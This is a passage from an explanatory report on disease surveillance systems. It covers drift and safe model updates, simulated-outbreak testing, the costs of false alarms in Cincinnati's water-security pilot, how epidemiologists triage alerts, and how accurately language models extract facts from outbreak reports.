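| Laboratory results | The usual share of tests is positive | More tests are positive, if a suitable test exists | No samples match the false visits |
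| A call to the hospital | Real patients with the usual illnesses | Patients with something in common | The hospital has no such patients |
| Later admissions and prescriptions | The usual number per visit | Often more than usual | None for the false visits |

No single row is decisive. An outbreak can begin in the week a hospital joins the network. A dishonest employee might forge prescriptions as well as visits, although forging several independent sources is harder than forging one.

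*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, distinguishes changes in the outside world from data faults such as mismatched formats. It also notes that failures often affect only part of the data and don't show up in overall measures. Testing each hospital and age group separately would help locate these failures, though more tests mean more false alarms.

A measure of data quality can also help users interpret warnings. *Impact of Primary Health Care Data Quality on Infectious Disease Surveillance* describes a Brazilian warning system with a built-in quality index. The researchers compared warnings from real-time data with warnings from the same data after late records had arrived. The two sets of warnings agreed most often in municipalities where data quality was suitable in more than 60% of weeks. A warning from a municipality with poor data may therefore reflect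 missing records rather than illness.

### A safe update, step by step

If the department has found real drift and wants to retrain its classifier, it should first quarantine the new data. The current model still uses the new records for daily alerts, but staff keep them out of training until they have removed duplicates, verified the senders and resolved any open alerts. They then save a dated copy of the approved data. The 24-hour quarantine that Kloft and Laskov suggested for network traffic would be too short here, but a month-long quarantine would leave a sequence classifier mislabeling new lineages until it could be retrained.

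Next, the old and new models run side by side on the same incoming data, while staff act only on alerts from the old one. Nguyen and colleagues list this method, called shadow deployment, among the possible responses to a drift warning, along with retraining and a deeper audit. Staff should concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. A similar comparison showed that pangoLEARN was assigning the BA.2.3 label too often. Staff should also check some cases where the models agree, because both may be wrong.

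Shadow deployment rarely lasts long enough to measure sensitivity. If the new model detects all ten outbreaks that occur, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, because a model with that sensitivity would detect ten out of ten about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, the department would need the model to detect 59 outbreaks without a miss, which is more than any county is likely to have in a few months.

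The department tests the new model on simulated outbreaks and on held-out data, meaning records the model was not trained on. The held-out records should come from a later period than the training data, because a random split would let the model learn from the same weeks it is tested on. They should also include past outbreaks that the old model detected, so that the department notices if the new one misses them.

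If the new model passes, the department can release it in a few districts and then everywhere, and record the model version with every alert. Without that record, nobody will know later whether a jump in alerts came from disease or from the update. Changing models in the middle of an investigation is unwise unless the old one is clearly failing.

Finally, the department should be able to return to the old model, so it should keep that model together with its thresholds, baseline data, keyword lists and the software that prepares its inputs. An old classifier may not work properly with messages in a new format, and an old alerting rule will still give wrong results if its baseline contains false records. The department should also decide before the release what would trigger a return to the old model, such as twice the expected number of alerts for two weeks with no confirmed illness.

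### When a model retrains on its own alerts

Letting the model retrain automatically, with every alert day labelled an outbreak and every other day labelled normal, would avoid most of these steps but put the model's own errors into its training data. The system in the earlier example ran for 1,000 days, detected 8 of 10 outbreak days and raised 30 false alarms. Retraining it this way would label 38 days as outbreaks, 30 of which were ordinary, and label the two missed outbreak days as normal.

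A new model that reproduced the old alerts exactly would have 100% sensitivity and 100% PPV according to these labels, but its true sensitivity would be 80% and its true PPV 21%. A CUSUM test on the same labels would never detect a problem, because the labels come from the system's own alerts. The model could also get worse with each round of retraining. If many of the false alarms were on Mondays, for example, it might learn that a busy Monday is a sign of an outbreak.

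Automatically removing every alert from the baseline keeps detected outbreaks from raising the expected level, but it can also increase false alarms. Some alerts are just the highest counts on ordinary days. Removing them lowers the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers the threshold, so more ordinary days raise alerts and are removed too.

Removing flagged days from the baseline can raise the false-alarm rate, and the size of the increase depends on the threshold. *Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2008) describes displays that mark a count yellow if it has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. If counts follow a bell curve and the software removes every yellow day from a long baseline, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% and settles at almost 15%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the rate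 hardly changes.

The remedy for both problems is to have a person decide whether each alert was real before it affects the model, and to put ordinary high counts back into the baseline. Someone also labels a random sample of records without alerts, so that the model can learn from its misses.

### Testing with artificial outbreaks

Most surveillance data contain too few confirmed outbreaks to test a model properly, and the official record of an outbreak may be wrong. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of the Performances of an Algorithm* describes a French database with the date and herd of every official report of bluetongue, a cattle disease, from 2008–2009. The study did not treat these reports as the standard of truth, because farmers and vets were suspected of missing many early cases of an unfamiliar disease.

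The usual alternative is to add artificial outbreaks to real counts, as Craig and colleagues did for the Solomon Islands. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to daily counts from Seattle and King County and compared six algorithms. The alert rate was fixed at 1% so that no algorithm could look more sensitive by raising more alerts.

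Positive predictive value (PPV) has little meaning in tests with inserted outbreaks, because the tester chooses how common outbreaks are. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* describes a study that inserted 233 week-long outbreaks 15 days apart. If one began every 15 days, almost half of all days had an outbreak, and a system with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity would have a PPV of about 96%. If only 1% of days had an outbreak, the same system would have a PPV of about 21%. The study reported sensitivity at a fixed specificity, which doesn't depend on how common outbreaks are.

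Unrecognised real outbreaks in the background data can also cause errors, because the alarms they trigger are counted as false. This could have made specificity and PPV look worse than they were in the Solomon Islands and in the New York City study, *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the background as well, as *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* did for 21 algorithms. But a simulated background may leave out the holidays, coding changes and broken connections that cause false alarms in practice.

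The choice between real and simulated background data can reverse the ranking of detection methods. Kulessa and colleagues tested WSARE 3.0, a program that learns how conditions such as the season and day of the week affect the mix of patients. On fully simulated data, it had the shortest average detection delay of any method they tested, about 0.8 days for a 14-day outbreak. But WSARE's developers had also designed the simulator that produced those data.

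For the other test, Kulessa and colleagues made 100 copies of real emergency-department records and added a one-day outbreak to each. WSARE 3.0 now missed about 85% of the outbreaks, averaged over false-alarm rates below 5%. A simple statistical test on every combination of one or two patient characteristics missed about 22%. When the researchers removed season and day of the week from WSARE 3.0, it missed only 57%, so it seems to have relied on patterns that did not hold in the real hospital.

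The second test was biased towards methods that check pairs of patient characteristics, because the researchers defined 71 of the 100 outbreaks by two characteristics, such as age and fever. How the data are prepared also matters. In *Early Detection of Meningitis Outbreaks*, a CUSUM test detected artificial outbreaks well, but its false-alarm results contradicted those of an earlier study. The researchers suggest that this may be because they processed the data first instead of using raw counts.

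Artificial outbreaks also reflect their designers' expectations. Burkom and colleagues point out in their article on tradeoffs that a real attack may not resemble the modelled one, and that there is little detailed data on large attacks with which to check the model. A department can use these tests to reject a bad update, but a good result applies only to the kinds of outbreak simulated.

### The 2026 biothreat prize

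The Department of Homeland Security is using a blinded test to evaluate new detection algorithms. Only the organisers know which samples contain a threat, so competitors can't adjust their algorithms to fit the answers or report only their successes.

The federal listing *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026) describes a contest, with prizes totaling $999,990, for algorithms that detect "known, novel, and unknown biological threats" in environmental metagenomic data. ExecutiveGov reports that the contest has proposal, prototype and final blinded validation stages, and that competitors must provide explainable results with confidence scores.

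DHS announced eight finalists in November, as reported in Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026):

- Convergent Animal & Human LLC, Kansas
- Todd Treangen, Lauren Stadler and Yousif Shamoo, Rice University
- Aptive Resources, Virginia
- Candace Chan and team, University of Texas at Austin
- Valthos, San Francisco
- Turing Biosciences, Massachusetts
- Eleazar Eskin and Seungmo Lee, University of California, Los Angeles
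- Corvandi LLC, Washington, DC

Treangen co-wrote the 2018 article arguing that laboratories still need targeted tests alongside sequencing. Each finalist receives up to $10,000 and then develops and demonstrates its algorithm. DHS will choose up to three finalists for the last stage and pay them up to $75,000 each. They will compete for a grand prize of up to $450,000, a second prize of up to $150,000 and smaller awards. These sums add up to the advertised total only if the first stage had ten prizes, so DHS seems to have left two places unfilled.

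DHS wants to move beyond reference libraries because it expects some threats to be engineered by computer. Doing so would address the main weakness of current sequence classifiers. But an algorithm can't treat all unfamiliar DNA as a threat, because nearly half of the DNA in the New York subway study matched no known organism even though there was no attack.

Blinding makes the comparison fair but doesn't make the samples realistic. The organisers can include threats that are new to the competitors, but only ones they have thought of themselves. The test also needs a very large number of harmless samples. If an algorithm raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. BioWatch analyses about 219,000 filters a year, so that rate would produce roughly 650 false alarms annually. To show that an algorithm at least matches BioWatch's historical rate of one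 false alarm in 15,000 filters, DHS would need to test it on about 45,000 harmless samples without a false alarm. The announcement of the finalists doesn't give the number of samples or the highest false-alarm rate a winner may have.

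## What false alarms cost in work and trust

An epidemiologist can dismiss some false alarms in ten minutes at a desk, but others could close a stadium or lead a city to give its residents antibiotics. We therefore can't judge a system only by how many false alarms it raises. False alarms may also do harm later, if staff who have seen many of them respond slowly to a real alert.

### What one alert consumes

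Most investigations take little work because they end early. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* (Ding, Sauerborn and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in four rural Chinese counties that monitored clinics, primary schools and pharmacies. When the data looked unusual, staff checked the records, telephoned, visited the site or ordered laboratory tests. Of the 40 signals they dealt with in 15 months, they dismissed 12, kept a closer watch on 23, and confirmed five as outbreaks of influenza, chickenpox or mumps.

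Verifying signals cost 8,397 yuan (about $1,330) in 2012, or 0.8% of the system's operating costs. Staff time for collecting the data cost 45 times as much. Even if only half of the 40 signals came in 2012, verification cost an average of about $67 per signal. That figure is probably too low, because 36 of the signals came from Jiangxi, and the accounts list no verification cost for county disease-control staff there, even though verification was part of their job.

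An Ebola warning system in the Democratic Republic of the Congo cost $353,525 in three health zones between August 2018 and June 2020, according to *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease*. That is at least $1.80 per alert and $438 per case detected. For every case, the teams received 242 alerts and validated 38, so the cost per validated alert was about $12. These figures cover the whole system, including telephones and data managers, but the list of costs doesn't include laboratory tests. Half of the money went on ambulances and fuel.

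From January 2008, Cincinnati, Ohio, ran a pilot system to detect contaminated drinking water, partly by monitoring emergency calls, ambulance records, hospital visits and calls to a poison centre. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) reports how long health staff spent on 39 false alarms from emergency calls. The median was 10 minutes per alarm, with a range of 3 to 60. The monthly average fell from about 30 minutes to 10 as staff gained practice.

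A real event would take longer to investigate. In a drill with a simulated poisoning, the poison centre, health officials and the water utility needed about an hour and a half to agree that contamination was possible. But alerts waited a median of almost ten hours before anyone looked at them, often because they arrived at night or at a weekend, and the longest wait was six and a half days.

False alarms can place a heavy burden on the public when officials act before they are sure. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (Haas, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) describes how officials in Alamosa, Colorado, ordered residents to use bottled water in March 2008 after a quick screening test found bacteria, without waiting for confirmation. The contamination was real, and the *Salmonella* outbreak led to 436 documented cases, but a false positive would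 have put the same burden on the whole town.

*Diagnostic tool or screening programme?*, a paper about COVID-19 tests for people without symptoms, points out that false positives in mass testing mean some uninfected people have to isolate. These false results also add noise to the surveillance data, which can make a real change in infections harder to detect.

### The 911-call system

Cincinnati's system screened calls to 911, the American emergency number, for complaints that contaminated water might cause, such as abdominal pain, seizures and fainting. Every hour, it scanned the past three weeks of calls for clusters in space and time. It emailed an alert to health staff and the water utility if chance alone would produce a cluster that strong less than 2.5% of the time.

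One such test a day would produce about nine false alarms a year, but the system ran 24 overlapping tests a day and produced about 64. Haas and colleagues, two of whom worked for EPA, counted 85 alerts between January 2008 and May 2009, or about five a month. None indicated contaminated water or any other public health event.

EPA attributes all the alerts to background variation, but the 34 calls in the largest cluster may well have had a common cause. They came on 14 September 2008, when the remains of Hurricane Ike hit the city and cut off power to 90% of residents. The alert was false as a warning of poisoned water, though an emergency manager might have found it useful.

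The staff who received the alerts complained that there were too many. Investigating them took little time, since 85 investigations of 12 minutes each would take 17 hours, or about an hour a month. But the 911 calls were only one part of a warning system that also monitored water quality, customer complaints and break-ins. The whole system produced an average of 152 false alarms a month in its first phase, according to a second volume of EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014). The alerts were also unconvincing, because the clusters were small, with an average of nine calls and a minimum of three, and the emails contained little medical information.

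From May 2009, at the users' request, an extra rule limited alerts to clusters of more than 16 calls. This rule would have left 7 of the 85 alerts in the earlier data. Over the next 13 months the system sent one alert, for 19 calls spread over 29 square kilometres, and Haas and colleagues count it as false too.

The fall from five alerts a month to one in 13 months is larger than we would expect from the rule alone. If clusters of more than 16 calls had continued at their earlier rate, there would have been about six in those 13 months, and the probability of seeing one or none by chance would have been only about 2%. Two months before the change, the city had also removed three types of complaint from the screening and added one. In 2010, computer and subscription problems interrupted the data for almost two weeks in total. Either may explain part of the fall.

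Haas and colleagues accept that the rule lowers sensitivity, because a real event that leads to 16 or fewer calls no longer raises an alert. The size of the loss is unknown because there was no contamination to detect. In simulations, the 911 system detected 561 (80%) of the 702 poisonings it could in principle have found. The rate was at least 85% for every toxic chemical, but only 7% and 13% for two biological agents that people inhaled in the shower. EPA gives one rate for each contaminant rather than one for each set of rules, so the simulations don't show how much the extra rule lowered sensitivity.

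Depending on the contaminant, a median of 137 to more than 73,000 people were already ill when the system raised its first alert. Only some sick people call 911, so 17 calls can mean that a hundred or more people are sick. These figures suggest that the rule is more likely to miss a small accident than a large attack.

Staff made similar choices about ambulance records, which the system tested with the C1 rule. They chose not to receive alerts for single postcodes because there would have been too many. In May 2009 they also began to require an average of more than 1.5 cases per affected postcode, which reduced alerts from 47 a year to just under 15. They may have given up more useful information here than with the 911 calls, because the ambulance alerts had a better track record, with five of 77 valid over two and a half years.

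### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

As false alarms became rarer in Cincinnati, staff investigated a larger share of alerts. For the whole warning system, the share exceeded 90% in four of the last five months of the pilot. This increase may not reflect a recovery of trust, because EPA had not expected staff to investigate every alert before June 2009, and by then they had become faster at investigating. Haas and colleagues had expected that staff would be more likely to investigate every alert if there were fewer of them, but nobody completed a formal investigation of the single 911 alert that followed the new rule.

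People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces this to how designers choose thresholds. To miss as few critical events as possible, they make alarms go off at the slightest deviation, so most alarms are false. The article cites studies in which frequent false alarms reduced operators' trust, and others in which operators responded more slowly or less often. People rely on the automation more when their trust in it is high.

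Research on driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments in which people watched moving road scenes and heard hazard warnings. In the first, the warnings sometimes missed a hazard but never gave a false alarm. The second included both kinds of error, and participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and one that suggests they may also react more slowly to critical events. In two other studies, compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. In another, drivers with an imperfect system had an advantage over those with perfect alarms, because they had learned to ignore the system and were less affected when it failed to warn them.

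These results are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that a lower false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee a better response. People may ignore a warning because they don't need it. A driver can usually see the road, but an epidemiologist can't directly observe an outbreak in its first days and so should depend more on the alert.

Feedback also differs, because a driver learns within seconds whether a warning was true, while someone who investigates water alerts may never see a real one in their career. Every completed investigation is then another reason to doubt the system. But health departments have written procedures, and colleagues who notice if nobody has investigated an alert. We can't tell from the driving studies which influence is stronger.

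Very little of this evidence concerns biosurveillance. Officials disregarded several BioWatch alerts at major events, but possibly because the other evidence was weak. The Cincinnati staff wanted fewer alerts, but that doesn't mean they ignored the ones they received. EPA warns that too many false alarms may make people think a system is unreliable, and *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* predicts that people who repeatedly isolate for no reason may stop complying, even after infection has become common. Both concerns are plausible, but neither document compares how people respond after a few false alarms with how they respond after many.

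It can also be reasonable to take alerts less seriously. Suppose a new user has no idea how reliable a system is and considers every positive predictive value (PPV) from 0% to 100% equally likely. The probability that the next alert is real is then

(true alerts so far + 1) / (all alerts so far + 2)

The estimated probability that the next alert is real is 50% at the start, and 1 in 87, or 1.1%, after 85 false alarms. The user is right to be less worried by the 86th alert than by the first. Whether that alert is worth investigating depends on the resources an investigation would take and what it could save.

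### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of an investigation, L the loss it avoids if the event is real, and p the probability that the event is real. A department that investigates pays C for certain. If it ignores the alert, it loses L with probability p, or pL on average. It should therefore investigate when pL is greater than C, which is the same as

p > C / L

For example, if an investigation costs $2,000 and a real event has $1 million of avoidable loss, the threshold is 0.2%. The hypothetical department with 1,000 data streams had a PPV of only about 0.5%, but that is above the threshold. Investigating its 367 alerts a year would cost $734,000 and would save an average of $1.8 million from the 1.8 real events among them, a net saving of more than $1 million.

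The user who has seen 85 false alarms should also continue, because the estimate of 1.1% is well above the 0.2% threshold. At the Cincinnati rate, the estimate would fall below the threshold only after about eight years of alarms, all of them false. However, the starting assumption favors the system. Serious water contamination is rare, so a well-informed user would have started with a much lower estimate.

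Cincinnati's investigations cost much less than $2,000 each. At $60 an hour, ten minutes of staff time costs $10, and the threshold for a $1 million loss falls to 1 in 100,000. With 64 alerts a year, the investigations would pay for themselves if the alerts revealed one such event about every 1,600 years. By this arithmetic, the users should have kept all 85 alerts. They didn't want to, which suggests that staff time was not the main burden, or that they did not believe a cluster of nine calls could reveal such an event.

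L is the most uncertain part of the rule, because it covers only the damage an investigation would prevent. Haas and colleagues describe the 1993 *Cryptosporidium* outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, which affected over 400,000 people. Calls about diarrhoea to a nursing hotline rose sharply five days before the city told residents to boil their water. An alert on the first day of that rise might have prevented many cases, but not those of people who had already drunk the water.

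Suppose investigators recognise only half of real events, and doctors would have found half of those just as soon without the alerts. The average avoidable loss falls from $1 million to $250,000 and the threshold rises to 0.8%, so the hypothetical department's alerts are no longer worth $2,000 each.

Delays in investigating alerts also reduce the losses that a warning system can prevent. In one of EPA's simulations, a fast-acting poison killed about 1,750 people without the system and about 750 with it, mainly because the utility warned the public within six hours. The model assumed that staff would begin investigating health alerts at once. Staff took a median of almost ten hours to begin investigating the real 911 alerts, and with a delay that long the warning would have saved far fewer lives.

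C, the average cost of a false alarm, should include the cost of any mistaken response. If 1% of false alarms led to a needless closure costing $500,000, the average false alarm would cost $5,000 more, and this increase alone would exceed the cost of the investigation. The threshold would rise from 0.2% to about 0.7%.

The same reasoning applies to the decision to buy a system. Cincinnati's whole warning system cost about $19 million over an assumed 20-year life. EPA estimated how much the system would save in simulated incidents, and the table compares those savings with the cost. The last column shows how likely one such incident would have to be in 20 years for the system to pay for itself.

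| Contaminant (scenario with the median saving) | Saving | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance Chemical 1 | $6 million | None, as the system costs more |
| Toxic Chemical 5 | $72 million | 26% |
| Toxic Chemical 6 | $2.6 billion | 0.7% |
| Biological Agent 3 | $145 billion | 0.01% |

The answer depends almost entirely on which poison we assume. EPA calls the probability of a significant incident unknown but presumably very low. It bases much of its case on other benefits, such as better knowledge of water quality and closer cooperation between agencies, most of which it could not express in dollars.

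PPV is an average across alerts, while p is the probability that a particular alert is real. A system with a PPV of 0.5% may produce a few alerts with a 5% chance of being real and many with a 0.1% chance, and only the first kind justifies spending $2,000. If a $50 phone call rules out nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real event, the average false alarm costs $250 and the threshold falls to about 0.025%, so the 0.1% alerts are worth checking too. If the call sometimes dismisses a real event, the avoidable loss also falls, which pushes the threshold back up.

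### Limited staff and lost trust

The basic rule assumes that a department can investigate every alert that passes the threshold. If the hypothetical department had time for only 100 of its 367 alerts a year and chose them at random, it would investigate about 27% of the real ones, or one every two years. It would do better to start with the alerts that offer the largest expected saving per hour of work.

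When staff are fully occupied, the cost of an investigation is the value of the work they put aside. An epidemiologist whose time costs $2,000 might otherwise have traced a measles patient's contacts, which could be worth $5,000. The PPV needed to justify an investigation then rises to 0.5%, slightly above the department's 0.49%, so the average alert is no longer worth investigating.

False alarms are probably the biggest burden in small places. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* reports that Canadian health units serving fewer than 150,000 people had limited resources to respond to syndromic alerts. Their data were also less stable because they had few daily visits and often relied on one hospital. Their alerts may therefore be the hardest to interpret, even though they have the least time to investigate them.

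Lost trust matters mainly when deciding whether to send an alert. Suppose the department lowers its alert threshold and receives 100 more alerts a year, of which 0.3% are real. Investigating them costs $200,000 and saves $300,000 on average, so the basic rule favours them. But if the extra false alarms make staff respond too late to one in ten of the 1.8 real alerts the department already received each year, it loses another $180,000 a year. The total cost is then $380,000, which is more than the change saves. Each extra alert costs $1,800 in lost trust on top of $2,000 for the investigation, so the probability of being real needed to justify it rises from 0.2% to 0.38%.

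The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the studies of drivers give no good basis for a better one. If false alarms didn't reduce trust at all, the department should accept the extra alerts. A department could test for this effect by recording how long staff take to open each alert and checking whether the delay grows after a run of false alarms. Cincinnati already recorded these times, but it changed its rules and its expectations of staff so often that the effect of false alarms can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

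Cincinnati keeps weak signals without sending an alert for each one. Unusual clusters of 16 calls or fewer still appear on the investigators' screen, but they no longer trigger an email. Someone already worried about the water can look them up, although they are of little use otherwise.

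## How people check alerts

Epidemiologists close most alerts after checking the underlying records and finding an ordinary explanation. They can do this because they have access to evidence the model didn't receive, such as what a nurse tells them by phone. But they also dismiss some real events, and they can review only a limited number of alerts each day.

### One alert from start to finish

The county in the C2 example had a threshold of 27.9 respiratory visits and recorded 29. The epidemiologist first checks whether all 29 are genuine. *Visualization techniques and graphical user interfaces in syndromic surveillance systems* (Moore, Edge and Kurc, 2008) describes a screen in CDC's BioSense system that showed what percentage of the expected records had arrived from each source. A figure well above 100% suggests duplicates or a new hospital, and a low one suggests a broken connection.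 Here, one hospital has sent the same record twice. The corrected count of 28 is still just above the threshold, so the alert stays open.

Missing records also need attention, because they can hide an outbreak and ESSENCE raises no alert for a low count. According to Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025), health departments often don't discover that a laboratory has reported nothing for months until they review trends. In the article's proposal, AI agents would monitor each facility's reporting, send reminders and even telephone the laboratory, under a person's supervision. This seems a sensible place to start using AI, since an unnecessary reminder does little harm.

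The epidemiologist then breaks the count down by hospital, age and home postcode. Suppose eight of the 28 patients are over 75, went to the same hospital and live in the same postcode. Pharmacy sales and school absences are normal, which is evidence against a county-wide epidemic but not against a small local outbreak.

The epidemiologist then calls the hospital. A nurse confirms that the patients exist and that triage staff haven't changed how they record complaints. She also mentions that six of the eight live in one nursing home, a detail missing from the data. The hospital tests the six for common respiratory viruses, and four have influenza. Negative results for all six would not have ruled out an outbreak, because the patients could have had an illness the tests don't detect.

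The epidemiologist now escalates the alert to the county's medical officer, who can arrange antiviral drugs for the residents. If the patients had had nothing in common, the epidemiologist would have closed the alert or set a date to look again.

Either way, the epidemiologist records the decision, the evidence and the reason. The reason affects what the department does next, because a duplicate message calls for a software repair, while an unexplained rise may need another look if it continues. It may also become a label when the department retrains its model. *Real-Time Microbiology Laboratory Surveillance System to Detect Abnormal Events and Emerging Infections* (Abat, Chaudet and colleagues, 2015) describes a useful example from Marseille. In July 2013, hospital staff traced an alarm about a rare bacterium, *Aeromonas hydrophila*, to infected leeches that doctors had used to treat a patient.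 When the same bacterium caused another alarm eight months later, anyone who looked up the first case would have known to ask about leeches, which were again the cause.

### What a second look gains and loses

Suppose 0.5% of alerts are real, as for the hypothetical department with 1,000 data streams. Suppose also that a reviewer recognises 90% of the real alerts (sensitivity) and dismisses 95% of the false ones (specificity). Of 10,000 alerts, 50 are real and 9,950 are false. The reviewer passes on 45 real alerts and about 498 false ones, so the positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 0.5% to 45 / 543, or about 8%. The reviewer wrongly dismisses the other five real alerts.

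The reviewer passes on a real alert with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.05, so each review multiplies the odds that a passed alert is real by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The odds rise from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 11. A second check of the same quality, such as a laboratory test, would multiply them by 18 again and raise PPV to about 62%, but the two checks together would reject 19% of the real alerts.

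The department gets about 367 alerts a year, and a single review leaves about 20 of them for more expensive investigation. The model misses a tenth of outbreaks before any review, so the model and reviewer together detect 81%. With two outbreaks a year, the reviewer would wrongly dismiss one roughly every five or six years.

These figures assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. That is unlikely if the reviewer only looks at a chart of the counts that triggered the alert, because a cold snap that caused the model's false alarm may mislead the reviewer too. If the reviewer dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, PPV would be about 2%. A phone call or a laboratory test is therefore more useful than a second look at the same chart.

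### Who does the checking

In England, a central team assesses all syndromic alerts with a standard protocol and passes only those that meet set criteria to local public health agencies. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* contrasts this with Ontario, Canada, where each local agency decides how to handle its own alerts. A central team sees far more alerts than any local agency and can recognise a coding change that affects the whole country. But it knows less about each town, and a badly chosen criterion would screen out the same kind of outbreak everywhere.

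The Ontario researchers tested whether a standard method would help local agencies. They assigned nine agencies to receive a common alerting algorithm and a protocol for checking alerts, while six carried on as before. Under the protocol, staff had to rule out data errors, look for clusters by person, place and time, and then judge the alert's importance using other information. Between October 2013 and February 2015, the agencies logged 1,969 alerts for respiratory illness. None reported detecting an outbreak as a result. Two agencies said that alerts had reassured them that the influenza season had begun, but they had used other data to decide that it had.

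Almost three-quarters of the alerts continued an earlier one, and 528 were new. If we treat those 528 as independent, up to about 0.6% of such alerts could signal a real outbreak even though none was found, so the 0.5% in the example is not unreasonably low. However, some of the alerts may have been correct but useless, because influenza was spreading and staff already knew it.

The protocol led agencies to check more alerts for data errors (24%, versus 8% in the other group) but to look for clusters less often (70% versus 85%). Among agencies with the protocol, large ones looked for clusters in about 80% of alerts and small ones in 55%.

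Small agencies had only part-time staff for this work, but the number of alerts can't have been the whole problem, because the 15 agencies averaged fewer than two a week each. At 15 minutes per alert, one person could have done a first check of every alert in the trial in an average of about seven hours a week. This favours the English arrangement for small places, although the trial did not test it and alerts would accumulate in the influenza season.

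The laboratory shared by Marseille's four university hospitals uses one spreadsheet to track how often each species of bacteria appears and another to track resistance to antibiotics. Each raises an alarm when a weekly figure exceeds the historical average by two standard deviations, and the second also does so for certain dangerous types of resistance. Laboratory staff review the alarms at a weekly meeting. If they consider an alarm valid, doctors and biologists investigate and can report a confirmed event to the regional health agency.

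In 55 weeks, the staff confirmed 16 of 31 resistance alarms and 6 of 21 species alarms. These proportions are much higher than the hypothetical 0.5%, partly because people at the meeting had probably already dismissed other alarms. With more than 600 species in the system, chance alone should have produced more than 21 alarms in a year.

Checking resistance alarms works best when a laboratory can repeat the test. In 17 cases, a single patient's bacteria seemed to produce an enzyme that destroys carbapenems, which doctors often keep in reserve for resistant infections. The laboratory repeated the test and confirmed 15 of these cases. The other 14 alarms were mostly about unusual numbers, and no test can settle whether a slightly high count means anything. Staff classed only one of these 14 as true, and they never found its cause.

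BEACON, the Boston University programme, checks written reports instead of counts. According to Boston 25 News, the analysts who verify what its AI finds work around the clock from 13 countries and cover 21 languages. They reported more than 1,000 outbreaks in the programme's first year, or about three a day. That total isn't enough to calculate PPV or sensitivity, which would also require knowing how many leads the analysts rejected and how many outbreaks the AI missed.

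European countries will soon try a similar division of labour. *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, reports that 40 epidemiologists and technical experts trained in Rome in November to use Epi+, a multilingual platform for event-based surveillance. Nine countries will start testing it in June 2027, according to Entrevue's *Health Surveillance* (2026). National authorities will still have to verify its signals, if necessary with field investigations or laboratory tests.

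### AI that reads outbreak reports

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has been testing whether AI can do part of the analysts' reading. *The Digital Health Perspectives*, published by the centre in July 2026, describes prototypes that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to extract facts from outbreak reports. It lists invented facts and slow adaptation to new knowledge among the limitations, and concludes that people must keep the final responsibility. The centre's August 2026 news item, *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, calls the research exploratory. It says that AI can combine scattered information faster than manual review, but that human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

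In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of an earlier system from the same centre. Three language models each extracted the disease, country, date and number of confirmed cases from a report, and the system took the majority answer. Precision is the share of extracted values that were right, and recall is the share of the values in the reports that the system found.

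| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 79% | 99% |
| Country | 99% | 93% |
| Date | 93% | 81% |
| Confirmed cases | 79% | 59% |

A reviewer with little time should check case numbers first, because about a fifth of those the system gave were wrong and it missed 41% of those it should have found. The best single model had a precision of 72% and a recall of 59% for case numbers. Compared with that model, voting removed some wrong numbers but recovered almost none of the missing ones.

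The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better. However, *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, still varied widely between diseases in how accurately it identified outbreaks in research papers. For Lassa fever, its precision was 83% and its recall 100%. For Zika, they were 49% and 45%, so about half of the outbreaks it listed were wrong and it missed more than half of the real ones.

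All these tests measure how accurately a system extracts information from reports, not how well it judges whether the reports are true. The European system read World Health Organization reports of events that the organization had already verified or assessed. A system that correctly copies a case number from a false rumour still gives the analyst a false lead.

### More alerts than hours

A team that gets 40 alerts a day and spends 15 minutes on each needs ten hours a day to check them all. With six hours available, it can read 24 and must leave 16. If the team picks alerts at random, it reads 60% of the real ones. If it recognises 90% of the real alerts it reads, it catches 54% of all real alerts. If it instead reads alerts in order of arrival and carries the rest over to the next day, it has 80 unread alerts after five days, and a new alert waits more than three working days.

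Ranking the alerts gives better results than reading them at random. If the 24 highest-ranked alerts included 90% of the real ones, the team would recognise 81% in the same six hours. Ranking also keeps the workload constant, whereas a fixed threshold produces far more alerts in a bad influenza season. However, the most extreme counts are often data errors, such as when a hospital sends a month of records in one day. If the list were sorted only by how unusual the counts are, the team could spend its day on broken connections. The ranking should therefore also account for how serious the disease is and whether a second source supports the alert. The team should still read a few randomly chosen alerts from the bottom of the list to find out what the ranking misses.

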